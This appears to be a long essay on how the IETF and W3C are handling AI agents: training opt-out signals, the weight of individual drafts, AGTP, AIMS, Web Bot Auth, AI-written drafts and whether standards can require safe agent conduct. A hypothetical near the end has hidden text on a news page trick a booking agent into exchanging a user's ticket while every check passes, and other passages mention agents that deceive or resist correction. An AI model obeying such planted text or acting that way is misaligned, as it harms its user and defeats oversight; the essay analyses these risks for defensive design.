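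Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called the companies' decision to back the draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site opts out. A site without these lines has technically stated no preference, but a company then receives no signal against training on its pages. On 28 November, eight days after the San Francisco meeting, Phillips (2026) still described the proposal in *One Signal, Three Decisions* as an individual draft with no formal status.

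### Why agreement is hard and refusal is easy

Most of these disputes are about money. In Toronto, publishers' representatives presented data suggesting that AI answers based on their pages were replacing visits from search engines. They also complained of garbled results such as "Frankenstein recipes". EDRLab explains that the dominant search engines use the same index for ordinary listings and AI answers, and that these companies claim a site that opts out of AI answers will lose its listing too. The boundary between "search" and "AI use" therefore affects whether publishers can keep their readers without supplying a competitor. Many publishers care less about training because they think, in Open Future's words, that "the damage has already been done". Leaving out AI use largely suits AI developers.

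Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a company has complied. A website can find violations of an ordinary robots.txt rule in its server log if the crawler gives its real name, which signed requests could help to establish. But a crawler that respects Kelley's signal still fetches the page, and the log looks the same whether the company later trains a model on that page or discards it. Advertisers' use of data after a "DNT: 1" request was similarly hidden, and AIPREF's charter rules out the audits that might reveal a violation.

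A company loses little by refusing in these circumstances, and it may not need to refuse openly. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for websites, pointed out that the four companies have not promised to avoid buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. A company could make its own crawler comply and still get the same pages elsewhere. Bannister called the signal "window dressing" but also described it as one more useful tool among many.

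An agent may also receive conflicting wishes. Suppose the railway refuses AI use of its website, and Ana, who doesn't read French, asks her agent to translate the refund policy. EDRLab gives the example of Adobe's Firefly, an image generator for professionals, which checks the preferences attached to content that its users supply. EDRLab thinks the same policy would be a "nightmare" in a personal translation tool such as DeepL. The IETF could define a label for the railway's wish, but that wouldn't settle whether the wish should prevail over Ana's.

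Some agent safety norms might fare better than these signals. Ana pays for her agent and can switch to another if it spends her money without asking, so its maker has a commercial reason to respect her wishes. People who don't pay for an agent but are affected by it, such as the Philadelphia police who received the false tip, are in much the same position as publishers, who aren't customers of the companies whose crawlers they want to restrain.

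### When a law refers to the signal

A voluntary signal can matter much more once a law or formal commitment refers to it, as GPC did in California. The European Union has begun to back signals in this way for AI training. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helped prompt the creation of AIPREF, and most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it. Cooper explains that signatories commit to follow the machine-readable preferences that websites express. European copyright law also lets rights holders opt out of an exception for text and data mining. EDRLab argues that an AIPREF signal in robots.txt would be enough to opt out, although courts would ultimately decide.

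The prospect of legal force also made AIPREF's work harder. Opponents of the AI use category cited the Code of Practice as evidence that the standard might not stay non-binding. Open Future considers this concern exaggerated because the relevant provision covers only training. But the working group's disclaimers did little to calm the opposition. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), which defended automated access to public information as a central value of an open Internet.

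GPC avoided much of this conflict because legislators had already argued over what counts as a sale, and the engineers only had to transmit a yes or no. AIPREF is writing definitions that oblige nobody to do anything but that legislators and courts may adopt later, so participants on every side have a reason to contest each word.

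## What weight does an individual submission carry?

Kelley's training signal was only an individual submission when four of the largest AI companies promised to follow it. Most agent proposals at the IETF also lack formal status, but they don't have backers of that size. An individual submission's weight depends mainly on who implements it and whether a working group adopts it, and readers can't easily judge either from the document.

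According to the IETF's page for Meunier and Major's first draft on signed requests, the draft "is not endorsed by the IETF and has no formal standing" in the standards process. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests when Meunier and Major last updated the draft in March 2026.

Each draft carries a similar warning that it should not be cited except as "work in progress". The rules also forbid anyone to claim compliance with an Internet-Draft, according to *The life of an RFC*, a guide to how the IETF works. But the standard text in each draft also calls Internet-Drafts "working documents" of the IETF, which sounds more official than it is. That text appears even on *The Emerging Application of AI in IETF Specifications* (Farrel, 2026), an April Fools' joke that proposes a standards body run by AI agents. Farrel remarks in it that nobody applies any test of quality to Internet-Drafts,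 and the joke was a current draft for six months like any other.

### How many agent drafts are there?

Nobody appears to have published a total for drafts about AI agents, so a count has to start from the file names. The IETF's directory of current drafts for 18 November 2026 lists files alphabetically, with most individual submissions under an author's surname. Of the first 109 drafts, from "abak" to "bandyopadhayaya", 17 have "agent" in the name, and all 17 are individual submissions.

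That 16% share is probably too high for the whole directory, because six of the 17 names begin with "agent" and so cluster in this part of the alphabet. Without them, the share is 11 of 103, or about 11%. But a search for "agent" misses four drafts about DAWN's work on discovery and another about recording approvals. *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) counted 2,185 current drafts in February 2024. If the directory is still about that size, it probably has between 100 and 250 current agent drafts, depending on how many of the rest belong to working groups. Drafts from 2025 that have since expired would add to that.

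The IETF now receives more new drafts across all subjects than it used to. It counted 733 between 1 November 2025 and 14 March 2026, according to its activity report (2026). A third of them arrived in the last four weeks, when authors hurry to post before a meeting. Excluding those weeks, the average was about 140 a month. Huston found that from about 2003 to early 2024, a month without a meeting usually brought 50 to 80. The comparison isn't exact, because the recent period includes a meeting in its first week. Agents account for only part of the increase.

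At least two agent proposals, the AIMS draft and Meunier and Major's proposal for signed requests, have become working group documents, but no complete count of adoptions exists. The IETF's agentproto page listed 12 related drafts in July, but no agentproto group existed to adopt them.

Marcelo Santos, a Brazilian researcher, has used the IETF's records to trace where drafts stall. His early results suggest that adoption largely determines a draft's fate, according to the abstract in the IETF's agenda for a July research session. Some differences that looked regional changed once Santos took adoption into account. Huston found about one published RFC for every five drafts since 1989.

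### Routes that look like endorsement

An author can get a draft published as an RFC through the Independent Stream even if no working group wants it. The Independent Submissions Editor chooses reviewers and decides whether the draft is worth publishing. The IESG checks only whether the draft conflicts with the IETF's own work.

*Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) describes how this worked for a short document that recorded how one software library already stored cryptographic keys. The IESG first asked the editor to wait until working groups had had a chance to take it up. The document's author presented it at a session for new security proposals, but no group was interested. It was published as RFC 8479 in September 2018, thirteen months after the first draft, and its author knew of no other software that used it.

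Huitema's study, RFC 8963, is itself an Independent Stream RFC. Its opening notice states that the RFC Editor "makes no statement about its value for implementation or deployment" and that such documents can't become Internet standards at any level. But it is numbered in the same series as TLS 1.3 (RFC 8446), so readers can't tell from the numbers alone that TLS 1.3 has the IETF's consensus and Huitema's study doesn't.

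The W3C's community groups create similar confusion. W3C's *Proposed Group* (2025) says that the AI Agent Protocol group would launch as soon as it had five supporters, and that the group "will publish Specifications". Most readers would probably take a specification on the W3C's website for a web standard, though the W3C treats it as a community report.

A member organisation can also ask the W3C to publish a document as a member submission, as the FIDO Alliance did with the designs behind WebAuthn. The W3C doesn't endorse a document by publishing it, and a working group still has to turn it into a standard. None of the W3C agent proposals described earlier were member submissions.

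### The Agent Transfer Protocol

Chris Hood's *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (2026) shows how far one author can take a proposal without a working group. Hood argues that agents need their own protocol because HTTP has no built-in way to state who an agent is, what it may do or who is accountable for it. AGTP requests carry this information in headers and use verbs such as QUERY, DELEGATE and ESCALATE instead of HTTP commands such as GET and POST.

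Hood chose not to extend HTTP partly because new HTTP commands need a full IETF consensus process and have to work with existing software. With a separate protocol, Hood can define new commands without waiting for that consensus, but has to persuade people to run the protocol.

Parts of AGTP address gaps that the working groups have left. In Ana's dispute over the ticket, its Owner-ID header would name the organisation responsible for each agent, a function that no IETF group's charter clearly covers. Hood's discovery service would rank agents partly by a "behavioral trust score", whereas DAWN's charter excludes ranking. The method for calculating that score could matter a great deal to safety, and no group has yet had to agree on it.

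Hood revised the draft eight times in 100 days, between version 01 (20 March 2026) and version 09 (28 June). Version 08 is 169 pages long. Its abstract refers to a basic set of eighteen verbs, but the heading of the section that explains them still has sixteen. Such slips are normal in a draft that changes so fast, but they make the text harder for others to implement.

IANA, which keeps the Internet's registries of numbers and names, has assigned AGTP port 4480 and registered addresses that begin with "agtp://". These registrations prevent two protocols from using the same number or name, but don't imply that the IETF approves of AGTP. The draft warns that pending patent applications by Hood may cover some of AGTP's mechanisms, though Hood intends the core to be free to use and is prepared to license the rest without royalties.

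The draft's header correctly labels it an "Independent Submission" with the intended status "Informational". However, in *AGTP*, an article for developers, Hood writes that the protocol "is being developed as an open standard at the IETF". This overstates its status, because no IETF working group is developing it and the Independent Stream doesn't produce standards. Hood mentions the IANA port earlier in the same sentence, which may strengthen the wrong impression.

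Other projects describe their status more carefully. Pilot Protocol, which has also submitted drafts on networking for agents, says its proposal "does not (yet) carry IETF consensus". News coverage can also exaggerate a proposal's standing. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, misreported the Vienna show of hands as a charter and called agentproto the "institutional anchor" for a whole layer of agent technology.

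Besides the draft, Hood has built a reference implementation in Python, a working registry and a gateway that lets an ordinary MCP server run behind AGTP. When a reader commented that adoption would be harder than the specification, Hood agreed. If a large cloud company deployed AGTP, the draft would matter more than many RFCs, but its formal status would not change.

### From draft to working group

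The two adopted proposals moved much faster than the IETF's reputation suggests.

| Stage | AIMS draft | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| First public step | Draft posted in March 2026 | IETF session in July 2025 on Cloudflare's proposal |
| Working group | WIMSE already existed | New group formed in autumn 2025 |
| Last individual version | 6 July 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Working group document | By 9 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
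| Time to adoption | About 6 months | About 13 months |

AIMS needed no new group and proposed no new protocol, which presumably helped. Its backing also grew, from four authors on the March version, by Kasselman and colleagues, to six by July, when the IETF's page for the draft also named Nick Steele of OpenAI and Aaron Parecki of Okta. All six attended the agentproto session in Vienna that month. A single author who doesn't work for a company in the industry would find it hard to match that presence.

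Attestation (checking what an agent is and where it runs before giving it credentials) was a separate layer of the model in the March version of AIMS, but became part of provisioning in the July version. The March version listed its intended status as Informational. If the working group keeps that status, AIMS will become an RFC that describes good practice but is not an Internet standard.

The Web Bot Auth architecture draft reached its sixth version in March 2026. Meunier and Major then posted three versions of the merged text before the Web Bot Auth group adopted it.

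Adoption is still an early stage. Huitema examined 20 randomly chosen RFCs from 2018 and found that they took an average of three years and four months from first draft to publication. Two years and ten months of that came before the IETF-wide Last Call. The final reviews and approval took three to four months, and editing took about as long. At this pace, AIMS would become an RFC in July 2029.

Publication could easily take longer. In 2024, Huston estimated that it took six to eight years, about four times as long as 20 years earlier. Castro (2022) also found that the time to publish had tripled and that the number of drafts before each RFC had more than doubled. Huitema's sample is small and older than Huston's data, so 2029 may be optimistic.

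AI products change much faster than drafts become RFCs. If someone had posted a draft on agents when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would have become an RFC in July 2026 at the average pace Huitema found. MCP didn't exist in March 2023. Its developers released the first version in November 2024 and revised it in March, June and November 2025 and July 2026. AI companies now release new models every few months.

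Five days after the Vienna discussion of the agentproto proposal, MCP's developers published the version without sessions that Maxwell Gerber had warned about. If an IETF group designs around a product's current features, the product's developers may remove them before the group finishes its first draft.

Moving faster also has risks, however. Grace Rachmany of the Decentralized Identity Foundation suggested in Vienna that the "fragmentation" worrying the proponents might be ordinary early experimentation, according to the IETF's draft minutes (2026). Rachmany also asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Once companies have built products on a design, replacing it can take years, as the history of OAuth and DNSSEC shows.

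A long process is easier to tolerate when people can use the draft in the meantime. OpenAI started signing requests and Cloudflare started checking them without an RFC. But the companies that implement first therefore make much of the practical decision before the IETF reaches consensus.

### Who was in the room

The IETF's attendance list for the agentproto session is the best available evidence of who takes part in this work. It has 368 names, most with affiliations.

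| Affiliation | People listed |
|---|---:|
| Huawei | 31 |
| Cisco | 18 |
| China Mobile | 16 |
| Ericsson | 9 |
| Nokia | 9 |
| Google | 3 |
| Microsoft | 3 |
| Meta | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| British, American and EU government bodies | 12 |
| Civil society and public-interest groups | 11 |

Huawei, Cisco and China Mobile together account for 18% of the names. At least 77 people, about a fifth, came from companies and institutions based in China, though several of Huawei's staff work in Europe or Canada. These are minimum figures, since about 40 people gave no affiliation. The proponents were at least as concentrated, since the eight presenters worked for five companies.

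Telecoms companies therefore had a much larger presence than the companies best known for building agents, partly because the IETF has always attracted people who build and run networks. The telecoms presence may also explain why the proposal concentrated on sessions, transport and moving different kinds of data together. The three people listed from Anthropic and OpenAI all wrote drafts described earlier, on agents' access to services or on training preferences.

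The list shows who registered their presence, but not who influenced the outcome. Nottingham's *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation* advises against attributing a participant's position to an employer. At most 210 people answered any one of the chairs' questions. Several of the sharpest objections came from people at small organisations or universities, such as Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin.

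On a generous count, about 3% of the names were from civil society. They came from Consumers International, the Internet Society, the IO Foundation, the Knight-Georgetown Institute and South West Grid for Learning, a British online safety charity. The draft minutes record no remark by the person from Consumers International.

Nobody on the list gave an AI safety institute or a safety research organisation as their affiliation. The British and American AI institutes are part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each of those bodies had two people on the list, so someone who works on AI safety may have been there. Researchers who study how models misbehave were at most a very small part of the meeting.

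The IETF as a whole looks somewhat different. In its 2025 community survey, 53.3% of respondents were from business, 22.2% from academia and 9.2% from civil society (IETF, 2025). About three quarters were from Europe or North America, 11.2% from Asia, 3.2% from Africa and 3.1% from Latin America. Women made up 9.3%. The survey covers only people who chose to answer, and it records where they are from, whereas the attendance list records whom they work for. But both suggest that the people who write these protocols are a narrow selection of those who will use them.

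### What consensus can claim for everyone else

Ana didn't attend the session, and there is no reason she should have. For such cases, RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, which Mark Nottingham wrote and the Internet Architecture Board published in 2020, sets out the principle that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. End users here are the people whose activities a protocol ultimately supports. For a protocol that manages routers, they are the people who use the network, not the administrators who configure it.

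For agent protocols, Ana is clearly an end user. Suppose an agent company wants to record everything the agent does so that the company can improve its products, while Ana wants the company to keep only what an auditor needs. RFC 8890 gives the working group a reason to prefer her interest. It doesn't give her a vote or a representative, and the group has to work out what she wants.

RFC 8890 warns that IETF participants have no special insight into what is good for users, and that their technical knowledge can even mislead them. It recommends consulting the people affected and those who work on their behalf. It is a statement by the Internet Architecture Board, not a standard that went through the IETF's consensus process, so its force depends on whether participants take it seriously.

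The principle is harder to apply when users disagree or when the person affected isn't using the protocol. The Philadelphia police officers who received a false tip weren't users of Claude. Someone looking for a flat may want an agent to contact fifty landlords, while the landlords want to hear only from seriously interested people. All of them are end users of the Internet, and RFC 8890 can't settle whose interests should give way.

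Rough consensus has a similar limit, because it reflects only the objections that someone in the group thought of and had a reason to raise. Consensus can be good evidence that a signature scheme works, because engineers from competing companies have tried to find faults in it. It is much weaker evidence that landlords or police officers would accept a rule about what agents may do to them.

This matters less for a message format, because people can usually decline to use it. A website owner who dislikes Web Bot Auth can ignore the signature headers, but a person affected by an agent's behaviour often cannot opt out. A working group that wanted to define how agents should treat these people would need better evidence of their views than an open mailing list provides.

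### The case for an open process

The IETF's defenders can reasonably argue that the alternative is less open. When an AI company decides how its agents should behave, it usually publishes only the result, if anything, and not who attended the meeting or which arguments they lost. The IETF publishes attendance lists, minutes, drafts and email archives. Without these records, outsiders could not count Huawei's staff or see that safety researchers were missing.

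A safety researcher who found a serious flaw in the AIMS draft could describe it on the WIMSE list without an invitation, and the group would have to answer. In practice, the researcher would need time to follow the discussion, and probably an employer willing to pay for that time.

The process also rejects or shrinks many proposals, including agentproto and DAWN. About four in five drafts never become RFCs, so posting a draft gives its author very little power over anyone else. The figure doesn't measure how many bad ideas the IETF catches, because many of those drafts were presumably duplicates, abandoned ideas or drafts absorbed into other texts.

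Review by implementers adds a practical test. Huitema notes that the project page for TLS 1.3 listed 21 implementations. Engineers who have to make a protocol work will notice an ambiguous field or an impossible requirement, but they are less likely to notice that the protocol makes life harder for people who don't buy their products. Implementers also decide which drafts get attention, since a group is unlikely to adopt work that nobody intends to build.

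### When drafts become cheap to write

This defence assumes that experts have time to read what people submit. Writing an Internet-Draft used to take enough effort to discourage people who weren't serious. Language models have removed much of that effort. Nottingham told an IETF research session in July that AI-generated drafts were flooding some groups. Participants were also sending long messages written with AI, and a few accounts seemed to be partly or fully autonomous bots.

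Nottingham also sees benefits in AI tools, which can translate for people who don't write English easily and help newcomers catch up on years of discussion. That could widen the range of people who take part. But Nottingham warned that openness "may be a vulnerability", because the IETF's authority depends on a limited number of experts, who may stop bringing serious work there if there is too much noise.

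The burden of AI-generated drafts falls mainly on reviewers. In a February thread, Kathleen (2026, *Re: AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*) compared such drafts with students' assignments. Reading an AI-generated assignment that the student hasn't read usually takes longer than reading one the student wrote, and Kathleen expected the same of IETF work. A reviewer has to work out whether an odd passage is a new idea or an unchecked mistake.

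Bob Hinden liked the idea of making authors disclose that they had used AI to write a draft. In a message quoted later in the thread, John Levine said he expected the people whose drafts suffered most from AI to lie about using it.

AI authorship is difficult to measure. *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026) analysed 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026. The method combines statistics about the text, such as average word length and the density of filler phrases, with ratings from language models. The current version uses four models, which score an extract of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens for qualities such as originality and technical depth. The method costs about 3.5 cents a draft, far less than an expert's time.

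Jiménez found limited use of a machine-like style and no sign that it grew over those four months. Authors seemed to be using AI more often but probably editing the text before they posted it. This is less alarming than Nottingham's account, but both could be true, because a few dozen poor drafts can overwhelm the groups that receive them without changing the average for the whole IETF.

Drafts aimed at DMSC, the proposal for secure collaboration between agents, had the highest median score, at 56% across 14 drafts. The median for the group on CBOR, a compact data format, was 12%. Jiménez attributes this ranking to subject matter, not authorship. Drafts about frameworks use abstract language, which the tool tends to classify as AI-written, while drafts about data formats are full of concrete detail. The tool also more often flags text by writers whose first language isn't English. A group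 that used such scores to reject drafts could exclude some of the people it has most trouble attracting.

Orie Steele, who co-chaired the IETF's agentproto session, compiled its draft minutes with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The minutes include a warning to check speakers' names and affiliations against the recording. If more participants learn about debates from such summaries, mistakes could affect what people think the group has agreed.

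Nottingham suggested that groups might set drafts aside until they had agreed on the use cases. An author could then no longer gain influence simply by submitting a long document first. The discussion of use cases would matter more, and people who represent users or study AI safety would need to join it before there was any text to review.

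## Can a technical standard require an agent to behave safely?

Suppose safety researchers joined a working group before it had written any text and asked for a rule that agents must not deceive people. The group would have to work out how to tell whether an agent had obeyed. A server can check most of the rules in today's agent drafts in milliseconds, but checking this one would require a long series of experiments on the language model, and the results might be inconclusive.

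### What an outsider can check

Some requirements can be checked from the messages an agent sends. The railway can verify a signature, read the limits in a token and refuse a request that exceeds them, without help from the company that runs the agent. For example, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, requires that when one agent passes authority to another, the second agent's permissions never exceed the first's. Systems that follow the proposal must check the whole chain of delegation.

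Other requirements can't be checked from the messages. The AIMS draft requires audit logs and forbids giving the language model access to credentials, but the railway can't tell from a request whether the agent's company has followed either rule. It would need evidence from the company, such as the logs, an attestation of the software that was running, or an auditor's report. This evidence usually arrives after the agent has acted, and the company may have reasons to leave something out.

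The hardest requirements to check concern how the model decides what to do. These include alignment-relevant requirements, which cover what an agent tries to do, what it refuses to do and how it responds to correction. An evaluator has to put the agent in many situations and record its choices. If the agent deceives nobody in 1,000 independent tests, the true rate of deception could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 cases in a million conversations. That upper limit applies to real use only if the tests resemble it.

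Standards bodies have written little about requiring agents to behave safely. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) describes honesty and loyalty as duties of browsers and other software that acts for a user, but it is a draft note, not a standard.

| Requirement | Main way to check it | In a current draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify yourself | Messages | Yes. AIMS requires an identifier and a credential; Web Bot Auth defines signatures for agents that choose to sign |
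| Stay within the granted scope | Messages | Yes, in AIMS and McGuinness's mission draft |
| Stop when someone revokes your authority | Messages for access; operator's evidence for the program itself | Yes. AIMS forbids further use of a permission known to be withdrawn; AAuth tells the agent to stop work |
| Get confirmation before a risky act | Operator's evidence, including the authorization server's records | Partly. AIMS covers how to confirm, but not which acts are risky |
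| Keep a log | Operator's evidence | Yes, in AIMS |
| Keep credentials away from the model | Operator's evidence | Yes, in AIMS |
| Disclose that you are an AI | Messages to a website; model evaluation in conversation | Partly. Web Bot Auth can mark a request as automated; no draft is known to require telling a person |
| Put the user's interests first | Model evaluation | Only as a duty in the W3C's note |
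| Do not deceive | Model evaluation | Only as a duty of honesty to the user in the W3C's note |
| Do not resist correction | Model evaluation | None known |

AIMS has absolute requirements about logs and what the model can read, so the IETF evidently doesn't insist that outsiders be able to see compliance in the messages. Still, an auditor who visits the company can check fairly quickly whether it keeps a log, whereas no comparable inspection would show whether a model will resist correction next month.

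### Why the drafts go no further

Part of the explanation is that Bradner restricts the word MUST to cases where a requirement is needed for programs to work together or "to limit behavior which has potential for causing harm". His example is limiting retransmissions. A computer that gets no reply sends its message again, and if thousands of computers do this at once on a congested network, they make the congestion worse. A standard can require each computer to wait longer after every attempt, and a tester can check this by timing the messages.

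Bradner doesn't say the harm has to be to the network. Spending someone's money without permission is also harmful, so the restriction seems to allow a rule such as "an agent MUST NOT buy a non-refundable ticket until the authorization server has recorded the user's approval". Two engineers would usually agree on whether an agent had followed that rule, but they might well disagree on whether it had followed "an agent MUST NOT deceive its user". If the agent checks only one railway and tells Ana that €84 is the best fare, it may have lied, made a mistake or used "best" loosely.

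Bradner also tells authors not to use these words to impose a particular method on implementers when interoperability doesn't require it. A standard could therefore more easily require a result from agents than prescribe how to train a model to achieve it.

Kasselman and colleagues leave out the content of an organisation's policy for a different reason. They consider the settings too dependent on local risks, regulations and ways of working, and advise against standardising even the file format within their specification. A policy only has to be versioned, open to review and consistently applied. They also leave the criteria for compliance to each organisation, industry and jurisdiction. Two companies could both follow the draft even if one let its agents spend €50,000 without approval and the other required approval for €5.

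Each industry could have a common minimum, even though a hospital and a games shop need different policies. The draft mentions a precedent, FAPI 2.0, a stricter profile of OAuth for high-security uses. A group could write a similar profile of AIMS for agents that make payments, with a list of actions that always need approval. The group would have to find people who know which actions belong on the list.

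The agentproto charter left the model out of scope. It excluded agents' behaviour and "behavioral security", but kept user confirmation because that takes place in the protocol. The charter could accommodate Altanai Bisht's objection in Vienna fairly easily, since an audit signal that helps applications detect fake calls would also be part of the protocol.

This boundary is blurred in the proponents' own slides. According to the IETF, they wanted the session layer to detect agents stuck in infinite loops and to contain the effects of a fault. An infinite loop is a failure of the agent's behaviour, but a server can recognise one from repeated messages. Another proponent, Cullen Jennings, was less confident about security in general. According to the IETF's minutes, Jennings told the session that some uses of agents may not be solvable with reasonable security today, and saw that as a reason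 to bring the work to the IETF.

Other standards bodies might be better placed to define good conduct, but they have made little progress either. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) lists work on agents by the International Telecommunication Union, the China Academy of Information and Communications and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's initiative has so far supported a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization and a request for comments on their security. The IETF chose much the same subjects. The International Organization for Standardization's AI committee does relevant work, but its standards don't yet focus on agents.

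### The duties of a user agent

The W3C has gone further in describing conduct. Its *User Agents* sets out duties of protection, honesty and loyalty that a user agent owes its user. A user agent is software that fetches, displays and acts on web content for a person. Browsers are the most familiar kind, but the document applies the term to other software in the same role, which seems to include Ana's agent.

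The duty of protection includes stopping a web page from reading files on the user's computer unless the user selects them. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025) also allows for technical limits. A browser doesn't breach the duty by revealing a stable IP address, because it currently can't avoid doing so. Honesty means explaining what is happening in terms the user is likely to understand, without constantly interrupting them.

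The W3C's editors say the duty of loyalty requires software to put its user's interests ahead of those of its maker and everyone else. The software can still charge for its services if the price is fair and the user agreed to it beforehand. If Ana's agent recommends a worse hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer a commission, the agent breaches this duty even though every signature and token is valid. A tester could look for such bias by repeating the same request many times, with and without a commission on offer.

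These duties began in W3C's *Privacy Principles*. CADE's *The World Wide Web Consortium publishes Privacy Principles* explains that the W3C has formally reviewed and endorsed the document but doesn't intend to turn it into a binding technical standard. The fuller text on user agents has less standing because it is a group note, which neither the W3C nor its members endorse. It also doesn't present the duties as standalone requirements.

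The duties are still a useful model for writing about conduct, because they combine a general principle with examples of what does and doesn't breach it. But software owes them only to its user, so they offer little to outsiders such as the Philadelphia police.

### The case for doing more

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that training models to behave well isn't enough. It calls for shared systems outside the agent that trace its actions, shape its dealings with others, and detect and repair harm. The paper compares this to road safety, which depends on traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras as well as driver training.

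An agent ID, which Chan and others proposed in 2024, would identify each running copy of an agent and could include a description of the system and certificates about it. If the agent split a harmful task among several sub-agents, the ID could link their activities back to the original agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human review, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Services could then refuse to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn people about sites without HTTPS. This would give developers a commercial reason to add the safeguards.

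IDs and certificates must be widely adopted to be useful, because other parties have to recognise them. Some of the other proposals would help a single company straight away. An oversight layer watches an agent's actions and lets a person, or a trusted automated system, reject one before it takes effect. A rollback mechanism reverses an action afterwards, as a bank does with a fraudulent payment. Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents' traffic. If a malicious prompt began to spread between agents, a service could close the agent channel and keep its ordinary website open to people.

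Chan and colleagues' comparison with roads is imperfect because a speed camera measures the behaviour that the law restricts, whereas most agent infrastructure measures related things, such as an agent's tools or level of supervision. They accept that it may be hard to say anything useful about whether an agent will ever break a safety rule, and they want certificates to contain only claims that someone can feasibly establish. They call infrastructure a platform for policies and norms, not a complete solution.

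*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on permissions and distinguishes the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use. Restricting an agent to a task such as "draft a financial report" is hard because the task could involve almost any sequence of steps. Resources, such as folders and databases, are easier to list, and ordinary software can block access to them.

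South and colleagues propose that a user write, for example, that an agent may edit the folders for a project but not those containing financial records. A language model turns the sentence into formal access rules, which the user reviews. After that, the rules no longer depend on how a model interprets the sentence. The researchers argue that an agent's permissions limit the harm it can do even if someone tricks it or it is misaligned (pursuing something other than what people intended).

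The paper that proposes the method also describes its weaknesses. The user may miss a mistake in the translation, and an attacker may trick the model into writing rules that allow too much. If the agent asks for approval too often, users start to click "yes" without reading. Some limits also rely on another company's software to enforce them.

The framework could also let a service know what an agent is unable to do. In one example, a doctor's agent can read only text but logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. It ignores a specialist's video assessment and produces a diagnosis from the written notes, with a standard warning that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. The message format would then have helped with a safety problem that better encryption or narrower permissions would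 not fix.

Researchers have continued to call for such systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for infrastructure to identify agents and to detect and correct their behaviour, and for institutions that penalise unacceptable behaviour. It finds it unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes headers that describe an agent, as well as a system of supervision levels. These would need a common standard, but the paper leaves how to agree on one to researchers who study the governance of web standards. It notes that the interests of AI companies, publishers, infrastructure providers and regulators are "structurally opposed", which complicates the task.

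Standards bodies also have reason not to rush, because, as Chan and colleagues warn, an insecure standard can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another how to route traffic, but the protocol doesn't verify what they announce. In 2008 a Pakistani Internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally made it unreachable worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version with verification. A weak definition of "supervised" might be similarly hard to abandon if agent services all came to rely on it.

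### A valid request that does harm

Suppose Ana has a refundable €84 ticket to Lyon for 15 December, the only day she can travel. She tells her agent to exchange it for another train that day if the railway cancels hers. The agent receives a token that lets it exchange tickets at a price of up to €120.

On 14 December, the agent reads a travel news page on which someone has hidden a message to booking agents. The message claims that the railway has cancelled every train to Lyon on the 15th and that passengers must exchange their tickets within the hour for ones on the 16th. The trains are running normally, but the agent accepts the message and exchanges Ana's ticket for a non-refundable one on the 16th.

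The standard safeguards find nothing wrong:

1. The signature is valid. The request came from Ana's agent and nobody altered it on the way.
2. The token names Ana and her agent, allows exchanges and has not expired. The new ticket costs less than €120.
3. Ana has not revoked the agent's authority, because she doesn't yet know about the exchange.
4. Attestation shows that the agent is running the approved software. The attacker changed only what the model read.
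5. The log is complete and tamper-evident. It records that the authorization server allowed the agent to act for Ana and that the railway accepted the exchange.
6. The company's policy allows exchanges below €120 without further approval, so an auditor finds that the agent complied.

These checks all worked. They establish who acted and with what permission, but the mistake was about whether the trains were running. A misaligned model could have sent the same request on purpose, and the railway could not have told the difference. If the page misled thousands of agents, they could book every seat on the 16th, leaving none for people who needed them, without any agent exceeding its limits.

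Asking Ana for confirmation might not have helped. If the notification on her phone had repeated the agent's explanation that her train was cancelled, she would probably have approved the exchange. But if the railway had supplied the text, she could have seen that her original train was still running and that the new ticket was non-refundable. A standard could require services to supply the facts shown in an approval request, which would protect Ana without having to define deception.

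A narrower token that allowed exchanges only for trains on the 15th would also have prevented this mistake, because the railway would have refused the request. But someone has to think of each limit in advance, and limits also block useful actions. Another passenger might want the agent to exchange their ticket for a train a day later. South and colleagues acknowledge that formal rules become long and complicated when an agent has many possible tasks, and an attacker can look for whatever the rules still allow.

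### Limiting what an agent can reach

A more modest case for standards is that they might limit what a misaligned agent can reach and make it possible to stop, even though they can't give it the right goals. The railway example partly supports this. The agent spoiled Ana's trip, but it couldn't empty her bank account or read her medical records because its token didn't cover them.

This protection works only where a service checks permissions, so it would not have stopped the agents in the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents. To limit such agents, their own company would have to restrict their outgoing traffic.

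The limits also have to be narrow. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth was designed for a person who consents at a particular moment and hands authority to one program, once. If developers apply it to agents without changes, an agent may reuse the person's own token or hold a static key with very broad access. Either would let a misaligned agent do nearly everything its user can. The paper describes a safer arrangement in which a vault keeps the credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. A thief who copies the reference gets no usable credentials, and the vault can cancel the reference at any time.

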